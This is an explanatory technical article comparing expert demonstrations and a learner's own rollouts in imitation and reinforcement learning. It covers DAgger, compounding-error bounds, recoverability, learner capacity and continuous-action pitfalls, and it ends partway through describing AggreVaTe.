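# When a learner should trust its own rollouts over expert demonstrations

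## What demonstrations and rollouts each tell a learner

In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying an expert. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error, using a numerical score that its attempts earn. Imitation learning uses demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and the actions an expert took in them. Reinforcement learning uses rollouts, which are the same kind of record but with the learner's own actions. Roboticists have worked with both for decades. Developers of language models now do too, since a model can train on answers written by a person or a stronger model, or on answers it wrote itself. Many training pipelines combine demonstrations and rollouts, so the people running them have to decide how far to rely on each.

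### The basic terms, in a coffee robot and a sum

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a two-armed robot to make a double espresso on a commercial machine. The robot has to grind coffee into a portafilter (the handled basket), tamp it, lock it into the machine, fetch a cup, extract the shot and serve it within 200 seconds and without spilling. In a second example, someone asks a language model for the value of 2 + 3 × 4, which is 14. One of the model's attempts reads "2 + 3 = 5, and 5 × 4 = 20".

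A *state* is the situation in which the learner chooses an action. For the robot, it consists of images from three cameras and the positions of the joints and grippers. For the language model, it is the prompt plus the text so far. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) uses that definition and adds that when a model works with software tools, the state also includes whatever the tools returned. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to reinforcement learning, uses "state" for a complete description of the world and "observation" for a partial one. By that definition, camera images are observations. The looser usage, in which a state is whatever the policy receives as input, causes problems only when an expert can see something that the learner cannot.

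A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The robot's policy sets joint positions 50 times a second. A language model's policy gives probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The *horizon* is the number of steps in the task. A 200-second espresso takes up to 10,000 joint commands, the sum takes perhaps twenty tokens, and a long piece of mathematical reasoning takes thousands.

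An *expert* is any person, program or model whose behavior the learner may copy or consult. For the robot, it is a person steering the arms by remote control. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) also counts scripted controllers and previously trained policies as experts. For language models, the expert is often a stronger model, called the teacher, and the learner is called the student. An expert's behavior is not necessarily good. Human demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily, as Santana points out, and a learner that copies them perfectly also copies these flaws.

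*Reward* is the number that a step earns, and the return is the sum of rewards over a rollout. Amin and colleagues use a rule simple enough for almost any task: each step costs 1, a successful finish costs nothing more, and a failed one costs a large constant. The *value* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ onward if policy $\pi$ does the acting. Under this rule it is minus the expected number of steps left, as long as the attempt succeeds. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ takes over afterwards. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between them:

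$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose the robot holds the portafilter slightly crooked at the mouth of the machine, and its policy is equally likely to push or to straighten it first. If it pushes, it finishes 3,500 steps later on average, and if it straightens, 2,500 steps later. The value of the state is −3,000, the advantage of straightening is +500 and that of pushing is −500. These numbers depend on the robot's policy as well as the state. A skilled person at the controls might finish in 1,500 steps after either action, and under that person's policy pushing would have an advantage of zero. For the sum, with a reward of 1 for the answer 14 and 0 for anything else, the value of a state is the probability that the model goes on to answer correctly, which falls when the model writes "2 + 3 = 5".

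Data is *on-policy* when the policy now in training produced it, and *off-policy* when anything else did. Demonstrations are off-policy. Fresh rollouts are on-policy, but Song and Zheng note that a student's text goes stale as training changes the student. Having the teacher rescore old text updates the scores but not the states, which still come from the earlier student. "Offline" is a separate term for learning from a fixed collection of data, whoever produced it.

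### Whose states, and whose judgment

Trusting one's own rollouts can mean training on the states they reach, or learning from their results, rather than from an expert, what to do in those states. For the sum 2 + 3 × 4, a teacher's written solution would begin with 3 × 4 = 12, so it would never pass through the state "2 + 3 = 5, and", which the student has reached. Someone training the student has to decide whether to include that state in the training data. If they do, they also need a way to determine what a good continuation is. A teacher might continue with "no, multiplication comes first", while an answer checker would only mark the final 20 as wrong. A learner can therefore train on the states it reaches and still rely on the expert for what to do in them.

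Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced an algorithm called DAgger, put the difference into two formulas. Let $\ell(s,\pi)$ measure how far policy $\pi$ departs from the expert's action in state $s$. Let $d_{\pi^*}$ be the distribution of states that the expert visits and $d_{\pi}$ the distribution that the learner visits. Copying demonstrations means solving

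$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

whereas good behavior when the learner acts alone calls for

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

The expert's judgment enters both formulas through the same $\ell$, and only the states differ. Replacing $\ell$ with the task's own cost in the second formula gives the objective of reinforcement learning, which uses the learner's states and no expert. The second formula is also harder to work with, because every change to the policy shifts $d_{\pi}$. In most tasks nobody can compute $d_{\pi}$, so the only way to sample from it is to let the learner act.

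Recent papers on language models draw much the same distinction. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) sorts methods by where the training states come from and by what supplies the signal. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, sorts them first by the origin of the text and then by the kind of supervision. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) adds a third factor, the weight each state and action carries in the update. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) use the teacher as the judge in all four of their training objectives. The objectives differ in the source of the text and in how they compare the teacher's token probabilities with the student's. Choosing the teacher as judge does not settle how to make that comparison.

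| Method | Whose states | Whose judgment | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning (for language models, supervised fine-tuning) | The expert's | The expert's | The learner trains to predict the action that the expert took in each recorded state. |
| DAgger | Mostly the learner's | The expert's | The learner acts, and the expert names the action it would have taken in each state along the way. |
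| On-policy distillation | The learner's | A teacher model's | The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores every token of it. |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | The learner's | A checking procedure's | The learner makes several attempts, and the verifier marks each as a success or a failure. |
| Self-play | The learner's, among copies of itself | The rules of the game, or another reward | The learner acts with or against its own copies, and the outcome supplies the reward. |
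| Offline reinforcement learning on demonstrations | The expert's | A reward's | A learned value function scores the expert's recorded actions, and the learner favors the better ones. |

Offline reinforcement learning on demonstrations is the least familiar of these pairings. Amin and colleagues used it before their robot practiced on its own. They trained a value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and used it to estimate the advantage of each recorded action. The policy then learned from all of the actions, each labeled as having a positive or negative advantage. This let them use the states the experts visited without assuming that every expert action was good.

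The pairing can change within one episode. While the espresso robot practiced, a person could take over and correct it. Amin and colleagues automatically labeled every action in a correction as good and used the value function to judge the robot's own actions. The correction started from a state the robot had reached, so the states after it resulted from both the robot's and the person's actions.

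Judges also differ in how much feedback they give. An article from the AI company Thinking Machines, *On-Policy Distillation*, compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns the result once per game but not which moves lost it. A novice who watches a grandmaster sees a strong move at every turn, but in positions the novice seldom reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a teacher grade each of the novice's own moves.

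The learner can also be its own judge. Song and Zheng describe self-distillation, in which a version of the student that has seen a worked solution serves as teacher for text the student wrote without seeing it. The learner supplies both the states and the judgment, and only the solution comes from elsewhere.

### What demonstrations lack

Demonstrations cover the states that experts get into. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), NVIDIA engineers described a network that steers from camera images, and wrote that data from a human driver alone was "not sufficient" because the network also had to learn to recover from mistakes. A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few images of a car heading toward the edge of the road. The engineers therefore added images that showed the car shifted from the center of the lane and rotated away from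 the direction of the road. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes the same gap, using the example of a car near the road's edge that needs a slow, careful turn to get back. Self-play often visits such states, which are rare in expert logs.

Demonstrations contain some recoveries, but only from the kinds of mistakes the demonstrator makes. A driver who overshoots a turn and corrects has recorded one. A teacher model that never makes the mistake of adding before multiplying gives no example of recovering from it, however many solutions it writes. More demonstrations of the same kind mostly add detail about states that the data already covers.

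Demonstrations also carry the expert's limits. Amin and colleagues hold that an imitation policy can at best perform as well as its demonstrations. Their robot learns from a person operating two arms by remote control, so that person sets the pace, and human corrections do little for overall speed. Amin and colleagues' claim is too strong as a general rule, because a learner that copies many experts may smooth out errors that they do not share. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* describes another way to outperform the teacher. If the teacher goes wrong mainly in states that its own actions lead to, its advice may still be sound in the student's states, and the student can end up performing better. A plain demonstration cannot show that a better action existed, because it records one action per state, with no score and no alternatives.

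### What rollouts lack

The learner generates its own rollouts, so they contain its mistakes. If the model adds before it multiplies, its rollouts will often include the state "2 + 3 = 5, and". They cannot contain anything the learner never does. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in a hundred attempts, and training samples eight attempts per round. The chance that all eight fail, leaving the round with no example of success, is $0.99^8$, or about 92 percent. If the model's chance of success is zero, more rounds do not help.

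If an expert teacher judges the rollouts but scores only the token that the student wrote, a bad score makes that token less likely without identifying a replacement. Song and Zheng explain that the training step raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to the probability that the student already gives them. A token that the teacher prefers therefore gets almost no direct help if the student gives it almost no probability. To fix this, the teacher has to name its preferred token or show its probabilities for the alternatives. With physical machines, some attempts also do damage, and Santana lists the danger of trial and error among the reasons for using demonstrations.

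A learner also needs a grade to know whether a rollout succeeded, whereas it can at least presume that an expert intended a demonstration. The espresso robot's attempt may end in a good shot or a spill, and the joint positions alone do not show which, so Amin and colleagues labeled each episode a success or failure. For the sum, a verifier can compare the final number with 14. *From Rollouts to Recipes* (2026) uses this kind of grading. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and each response gets a 1 if it solves the task and a 0 if it does not. Essays and advice have no such check, so the grader is often a person or another model, and either can be wrong.

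Even when a rollout is graded correctly, the grade doesn't show which step caused a failure. As Thinking Machines observes, a student that learns its answer was wrong does not learn whether it used the wrong order of operations or made an arithmetic error, and a longer rollout provides no more feedback than a short one. One remedy is to estimate the value of each state in the rollout. The value function of Amin and colleagues predicts the negative of the number of steps left until success, so a sudden drop in value means that success has moved further away, and it points to the action that went wrong. But the value function is also trained, first on demonstrations and later on the robot's rollouts as well, so its accuracy on a new attempt depends on how well it learned from earlier ones.

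## Whether the learner must be trained in its own states

Copying demonstrations lowers the learner's error in the expert's states, but the learner will have to act in the states its own actions lead to. Training it in those states takes more effort, because someone has to run an unfinished policy and keep an expert available to label the results. For more than a decade, the theory of imitation learning supported making that effort. Since 2024, several papers have tied the need for such training to whether the learner can represent the expert's behavior and whether its actions are discrete or continuous.

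### What a mistake costs

Suppose a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the expert visits. The task lasts $T$ steps, and the best and worst rewards at any step differ by at most 1. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le T^2\varepsilon$$

Ross and colleagues take this bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. To derive it, start the learner and a deterministic expert in the same state and give them the same chance events. Their runs coincide until they first choose different actions. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the learner's error rate at step $t$ in the expert's states, so that $\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$. The first disagreement then comes at step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. After it, the learner may be in states that no demonstration covers, and in the worst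 case it loses 1 at that step and at each of the $T-t$ steps left. Summing over the possible times of the first mistake gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ is the number of steps at which the learner can make its first mistake, and the other is the number of steps that mistake can spoil. This growth of mistakes along a sequence is called compounding error.

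With $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 100, which is all the reward there is to lose, so it guarantees nothing. Actual losses are usually smaller. A learner that errs with probability 0.01 at every step and never recovers spends about 37 of the 100 steps in failure. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 items when the learner works from its own predictions, compared with 1 when it always sees the correct previous item.

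The harm a mistake does depends on whether anyone can repair it. *Recoverability*, written $u$, is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Formally, $-A^{\pi^*}(s,a)\le u$ for every action in every state that the learner can reach, where $A^{\pi^*}$ is the expert's advantage function. When the espresso robot pushed its crooked portafilter, a skilled operator taking over would have needed no extra steps. If the robot breaks the cup, no operator can undo it, and the loss may extend over the rest of the task.

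Now suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its own states. Consider a series of hybrid runs in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes. With $t=0$ the hybrid is simply the expert, and with $t=T$ it is the learner. Each increase of $t$ by one hands the learner one more step, which it takes in a state that its own earlier actions produced. The extra step changes the return only if the learner disagrees with the expert there, and then it costs at most $u$. Adding up the $T$ changes gives

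$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le uT\varepsilon$$

With $u=2$, the learner loses at most $2\times100\times0.01=2$, compared with 100 before. This slightly overstates the advantage of training in the learner's own states, because a 1 percent error rate is harder to reach there than in the expert's states. The advantage also depends on $u$ being small. If a single mistake could add 100 to the loss, both formulas would give 100.

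### How DAgger collects labels

Ross and colleagues describe earlier ways to train a policy in its own states, which shift with every update. Forward training fits a separate policy for each step of the task, in order, so the states at step $t$ depend only on policies that are already final. A thousand-step task therefore needs a thousand policies. SMILe, which resembles an older method called SEARN, starts with the expert in control and in each round moves a small share of the probability of acting to a newly trained policy. The resulting policy picks at random among all the policies so far, including the poor early ones.

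DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, produces a single policy:

1. In the first round the expert acts, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. In round $i$, the current policy acts, but at each step the expert's action replaces the learner's with probability $\beta_i$.
3. The expert names the action it would take in every state visited, whoever acted there.
4. The new labels join those from all earlier rounds, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
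5. After $N$ rounds, the trainer keeps the policy that does best on validation runs.

The weight $\beta_i$ keeps poor early policies from filling the data with states that a better policy would never reach. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual rule, in which $\beta_i$ shrinks by a constant factor each round. But the expert has to withdraw almost completely before the data reflect the learner's own behavior. Ross and colleagues prove that the states of the mixed policy differ from the learner's by at most $2T\beta_i$, in a measure that can never exceed 2. The bound is therefore informative only once $\beta_i$ is below $1/T$. For $T=100$, this happens in round 8 if $\beta_i$ is halved each round, and in round 45 if it is multiplied by 0.9.

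DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, the study of learners that commit to a choice in each round and only then find out their loss. Let round $i$'s loss be the disagreement with the expert in the states of that round's policy: $\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$. A *no-regret* algorithm does nearly as well on average as the best single policy chosen with hindsight:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)+\gamma_N,\qquad \gamma_N\to 0$$

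Each term on the left is a policy's error in its own states, which is the $\varepsilon$ in the $uT\varepsilon$ bound. At least one of the $N$ policies must have an error no higher than their average. So if some policy the learner can represent would imitate the expert with average error $\varepsilon_N$ across all the collected states, DAgger finds one whose error in its own states is close to $\varepsilon_N$. Retraining on everything collected so far is called Follow-the-Leader, and it is known to be a no-regret strategy when the loss is strongly convex.

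That condition holds for regularized linear models but not for neural networks in general. The guarantee also weakens as $\varepsilon_N$ grows. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cautions that DAgger's bounds depend on the error a learner can achieve in the states it visits and do not guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data. A learner too simple to copy the expert will have a large $\varepsilon_N$ however many labels it collects.

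### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A person labeled each game image with the correct steering, and the learner predicted steering as a linear function of the image's 25 by 19 pixels. Each of 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly alike and showed no recoveries. With SMILe, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, while with DAgger it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15.

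In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The learner saw a simplified picture and decided five times a second which of four buttons to press. It gathered 5,000 labeled states in each of 20 rounds. The score was the distance Mario covered on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger reached 3,030 when $\beta$ halved each round and 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round. With $\beta_i=0.9^{i-1}$, it was still improving when training stopped. This fits the calculation above, since the expert still made about 14 percent of the moves in round 20.

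The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations never showed Mario pressed against a wall. DAgger's learner also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner then labeled those states and the learner learned to jump out of them. Being stuck also produces many copies of the same state. Ross and colleagues suggest this is why a little help from the expert, which moved Mario along, gave slightly better results than none.

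The gain was small in the third test, on handwriting. The learner read about 6,600 words one character at a time, using its previous guess as a clue to the next. Treating each character separately gave 82 percent accuracy, training with the correct previous character gave 83.6 percent, and DAgger, which trained with the learner's own guesses, gave 85.5 percent. A wrong guess here affects only a small part of the next input, since the image of the next character stays the same, whereas a wrong move in Mario changes what the learner sees from then on.

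Labeling is the main burden. The kart run took some 20,000 steering labels from a person, and the Mario run took 100,000 labels, which a planner can supply easily. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that people find it hard to give good corrections while control keeps switching between them and the policy, because the system begins to oscillate. Many roboticists therefore let a person take over completely for a stretch.

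### The case for plain behavior cloning

Interaction alone does not remove the quadratic growth. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without further assumptions no algorithm avoids it, even one that can query the expert while it learns. DAgger's linear bound requires recoverability as well as interaction. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked whether fixed demonstrations make quadratic growth unavoidable.

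They studied behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning. Given $n$ demonstrations, the learner picks from its policy class $\Pi$, the set of policies it can express, the one that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}$$

If the expert is deterministic and belongs to $\Pi$, and the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

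$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon $T$ does not appear in this bound. For a class of a million policies and $\delta=0.05$, about 14,000 demonstrations bring the loss below 1 percent of $R$ at any episode length. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R=T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$. The corresponding bound for DAgger is of order $uT\log|\Pi|/n$, which is no better unless $u$ is well below 1.

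This does not contradict the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound, because the same per-step error can be distributed across demonstrations in very different ways. For example, a learner might disagree with the expert in 1 percent of the 10,000 states in 100 test demonstrations of 100 steps each. If all 100 disagreements fall in one demonstration, the learner would have followed the expert in the other 99 episodes, and its average loss is at most 1. If every demonstration has one disagreement near its start, every episode may go wrong, and the average loss can approach 100, which the quadratic bound has to allow for.

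Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an episode. This chance is the same in the expert's runs as in the learner's, since the two coincide up to the first departure, so distribution shift does not affect the bound. A departure reduces the episode's total reward by at most $R$. Fitting whole demonstrations with the logarithmic loss keeps the chance of a departure to roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$.

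This result requires the learner to be able to represent the expert and to use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, so that $\log|\Pi|$ need not grow with $T$. If each step has its own policy, behavior cloning's loss again grows quadratically, and DAgger can do better when mistakes are easy to repair. If the expert is stochastic, the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow as $T^2$, with or without interaction. Foster and colleagues also construct a task with two states, two actions and $u=1$ in which every algorithm, interactive or not, has a loss of order $T/n$. Interaction therefore can't improve on their bound in general, though it may still help in particular tasks.

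The choice of loss matters mainly when training stops short of the optimum. A learner trained to minimize the number of wrong actions gets the same guarantee as one trained with the logarithmic loss if it makes no errors on the demonstrations. If it falls slightly short of that, the resulting drop in performance can grow with $T$, but under the logarithmic loss it does not.

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues used an expert network for each of four tasks. They trained three themselves and used a ready-made one for Beamrider. They trained a learner with the same architecture on each expert's demonstrations, and scaled the rewards so that each expert's total reward stayed about the same at every horizon.

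| Task | What the learner does | Its shortfall as the horizon grows |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Controls the joints of a simulated walking figure | About the same from 50 to 500 steps |
| Beamrider | Plays an Atari shooting game with nine possible actions | The same or slightly smaller from 50 to 500 steps |
| Car | Changes lanes to avoid obstacles and reach a goal | Slightly larger |
| Dyck | Closes a series of open brackets in the right order, using a small GPT-2 model | Clearly larger |

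The bracket task is the closest of the four to language, and longer outputs did hurt performance there. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert needing more capacity to handle longer sequences. As evidence, they show that the size of the expert network's weights grew with the horizon, much more than in the Car task. Weight size is an indirect measure of capacity, but the explanation fits their theory, since a harder task calls for a larger $\Pi$.

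These results are compatible with the kart and Mario experiments. Foster and colleagues gave the learner the expert's own architecture, so it could represent the expert. The kart learner, a linear function of a small image, almost certainly could not represent the way a person steers, and the Mario learner, a linear classifier, could not represent a planner that simulates the future. These 2011 learners faced both distribution shift and a lack of capacity, and more demonstrations of the same kind helped with neither.

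### When the learner cannot represent the expert

A mismatch between learner and expert is common. A developer who distills a large model into a small one creates it on purpose. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, worked out what it does to behavior cloning. They measure how far a policy's distribution over whole sequences lies from the expert's by the Hellinger distance $D$, which is 0 when the two are identical. A good method should come close to the best policy in the class:

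$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\;\le\;C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(\pi,\pi^*)+\text{(an error that vanishes with more data)}$$

For the logarithmic loss, $C$ grows at least in proportion to $T$. Suppose the best small model has a squared distance of 0.0001 from its teacher. Ignoring constants, the trained model can have a squared distance of 0.01 on answers of 100 tokens and 0.1 on answers of 1,000. Any quality score between 0 and 1 can fall below the teacher's by at most the distance $D$. This limit is 0.01 for the best small model, but for the trained model it can be 0.1 at 100 tokens and about 0.32 at 1,000, and more demonstrations do not close this gap.

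Rohatgi and colleagues found a method, the $\rho$-estimator, that keeps $C$ constant, but it compares every candidate policy with every other on whole sequences, which makes it impractical for large models. A related problem occurs when the student gives almost no probability to a token that the teacher chose. The logarithmic loss then becomes very large and can distort the whole fit. If the teacher's probabilities are available, mixing a little of them into the student's during training limits the distortion and takes less computation than the $\rho$-estimator, but $C$ still grows with $T$.

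They also prove that linear growth is unavoidable for any method that fits one step at a time, including some interactive methods such as forward training. Collecting labels in the learner's states therefore does not necessarily solve the problem of a learner that is too small. The proof rests on a narrow example, in which the best policy's squared distance from the expert is only $2^{-T}$. It also concerns learners that try to reproduce the expert's whole distribution of behavior, which most tasks don't require.

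Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, considered a learner that only has to match the expert's return. Their starting point is an exact version of the hybrid-run argument:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^t_{\pi}}\big[Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*)-Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi)\big]$$

Here $d^t_\pi$ is the distribution of the learner's states at step $t$, and $Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi)$ is the value of letting $\pi$ choose the next action in state $s$ and having the expert finish the task. A learner can bring the sum to zero without copying the expert, as long as its actions have the same value as the expert's.

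One of their examples shows how much easier that can be. The learner sees a string of $n$ bits and chooses among three actions. Actions 0 and 1 are safe and equally good, while action 2 leads to a state with no reward. The expert picks 0 or 1 by some complicated rule on the bits. A policy class that can represent every such expert needs at least $2^n-n-1$ bits to specify one member, which is 1,013 bits when $n=10$. The expert's value function does not depend on the rule, and a class with two adjustable numbers can represent it for every such expert. DAgger would use its labels to learn the rule.

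Their algorithm, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation learning), never sees rewards. It works through the task one step at a time:

1. It runs the policies already settled for the earlier steps and asks the expert for an action in each state they lead to.
2. From its class of candidate value functions, it picks the one under which the expert's actions beat the learner's by the widest margin.
3. It makes the actions that this function rates highly more likely.
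4. It repeats the last two operations many times, and the average of the resulting policies becomes the policy for that step.

If the value class contains the expert's value function, OVI can come as close to the expert's return as its user wants. The number of labels it needs depends on the size of the value class and not on any policy class, but grows with the fifth power of the horizon and the inverse fourth power of the permitted shortfall. In a variant, the number of labels grows only with the inverse square of the shortfall, though the number of rollouts is the same as before.

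Without interaction, the same knowledge is not enough. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, one of them correct, where any method that learns from fixed demonstrations needs a number of them proportional to the number of states. Methods that choose actions by their estimated values can do even worse. In one pair of three-state tasks, such a method loses at least 0.25 units of reward on one of them, even with unlimited demonstrations. Two actions look equally good in the data, so the learner chooses between them at random, which can lead it to a state the expert never visited. Demonstrations that cover the relevant states well remove the problem, but Viano and colleagues do not consider such coverage easy to get. Knowing the reward function instead of the value function does not help enough either, because the reward function does not specify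 which actions lead to rewarding states.

They tested OVI on CartPole, Acrobot, LunarLander and Pendulum, which are small control tasks. The expert network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the learners had two hidden layers of 2 to 64 neurons. Behavior cloning and SPOIL, a value-based method for fixed data, received 10 expert trajectories. DAgger and OVI received 10 rounds of expert labels on their own trajectories. Each method ran with 50 random seeds.

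Behavior cloning and DAgger did well in all four tasks at full width, but their returns fell as the learner shrank. OVI had the best results across the range of widths and still performed well with 2 neurons per layer. SPOIL's returns generally fell faster than OVI's. In CartPole and Acrobot, the two value-based methods, OVI and SPOIL, clearly beat behavior cloning and DAgger, so learning values mattered more. In Pendulum and LunarLander, the two interactive methods, OVI and DAgger, did best, so training in the learner's own states mattered more.

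This is good evidence that a small learner can benefit from interaction, but only in small tasks. The experiments also use a simpler version of OVI than the theorem does. It has one network for all steps and mixes in some of the expert's states, which improved its performance. Viano and colleagues leave open whether OVI would work for distilling language models, where students are often much smaller than their teachers.

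### Continuous actions

The guarantee for the logarithmic loss relies on the learner choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. That is possible when actions are discrete, such as tokens or button presses. A learned steering angle will almost never match the expert's exactly, so the learner departs from the expert at the first step, and its performance depends on whether small departures grow.

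*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that a learner's errors can grow exponentially even in systems where disturbances die out, both when nobody steers and when the expert does. The expert in the paper's examples acts smoothly and deterministically, yet any smooth, deterministic copy of it can have an error in its own runs that exceeds its error in the expert's states by a factor exponential in the run length $T$. For example, a deviation of 0.001 that grows by 10 percent per step reaches almost 14 after 100 steps.

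The proof sets up two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, and the corrections that stabilize one system destabilize the other. Sending no commands would keep both stable but would not imitate either expert. Any attempt to match the demonstrations risks amplifying errors in one of the two systems. The result applies equally to offline reinforcement learning, because the data still doesn't show how the system responds to actions the expert never took.

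Simulations supported this. On a system built for the proof, behavior cloning with a squared-error loss drifted steadily further from the expert's path. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise and can represent several distinct choices, did better, and it improved again when it executed *chunks* of four or eight actions without observing the state in between. Sending random commands, or none, gave larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate and ended up smaller than those of every learned policy.

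So in stable systems, a different kind of policy may help as much as labels in the learner's states. Better demonstrations can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behavior cloning works if the expert's data are spread widely enough around its usual path. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* describes DART, which gathers demonstrations within a set level of noise around the expert's policy so that the data contain small recoveries. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies, action chunks and exploratory data. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in unstable systems, no method that learns from ordinary demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

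These are worst cases. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, but its shortfall did not grow between 50 and 500 steps.

### Checking whether a fixed dataset will do

*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* recommends behavior cloning when expert data are plentiful and cover the relevant states, and small deviations do little harm. A practitioner can test much of this before collecting labels for the states the learner visits.

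Capacity is the easiest to check when the expert is a model. Even a perfect copy of the expert has a logarithmic loss equal to the entropy of the expert's choices, which can be calculated from the expert's probabilities. If the learner's loss on held-out demonstrations stays well above this floor as data and training increase, the learner probably cannot represent the expert. Training a larger learner shows whether size is the reason. The floor is unknown for a human expert, but comparing learners of different sizes still works. If a larger learner is too expensive to deploy, the results of Viano and colleagues suggest training the learner in its own states and requiring only that its actions be as good as the expert's.

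One can estimate recoverability by running the learner, stopping it at a sample of states where it disagrees with the expert, and having the expert finish the task twice from each state, once after the learner's action and once after the expert's. The average difference in return is the typical loss from a mistake, and the largest difference gives a lower estimate of $u$. If the expert can repair mistakes with little loss of return, labels in the learner's states can teach the learner to repair them too. If a mistake ruins the episode no matter who takes over, labels on the states after it are of little use, and it is better to collect more data from just before the mistake. For a physical machine, this test belongs in a simulator because some of the mistakes will be expensive.

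The most direct check is to measure how often the learner disagrees with the expert in held-out demonstration states and in states from its own rollouts. Twenty rollouts of 100 steps require 2,000 expert labels, a small fraction of what the kart experiment used. If the learner disagrees in about 1 percent of states in both sets, distribution shift is not the problem, and more demonstrations or longer training should help. If it disagrees in 1 percent of demonstration states but 10 percent of its own, and the rate in its own states rises toward the end of the rollouts, mistakes are compounding.

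It is worth comparing the returns of the learner and the expert from the same starting states, at several horizons if the task allows it. Loss on held-out demonstrations can't replace this comparison. In Foster and colleagues' walking task, validation loss tracked the learner's reward closely under the logarithmic loss, but under squared error, policies with almost the same validation loss earned quite different rewards. Measuring how often the learner disagrees with the expert can also mislead, because a learner that picks a different but equally good action counts as wrong.

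## How far ahead to rely on an imperfect expert's judgment

DAgger trains a learner to match the expert and counts every mismatch equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give an example of how this can fail for a car near a cliff. Once the car is over the edge, the expert would keep going straight, which is easy to copy, so a policy that drives off the cliff can have a low imitation error. Matching is also a poor goal when the expert is mediocre. In both cases it would be better to score an action by its consequences, but those depend on who acts next and for how long.

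### Letting the expert finish

In Ross and Bagnell's method, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), the expert finishes the task after each action the learner tries:

1. The current policy acts up to a randomly chosen step. In the first round, the expert does this instead.
2. The learner tries some action in the state it has reached.
3. The expert takes over until the end, and the trainer records the total cost from the tried action onward.
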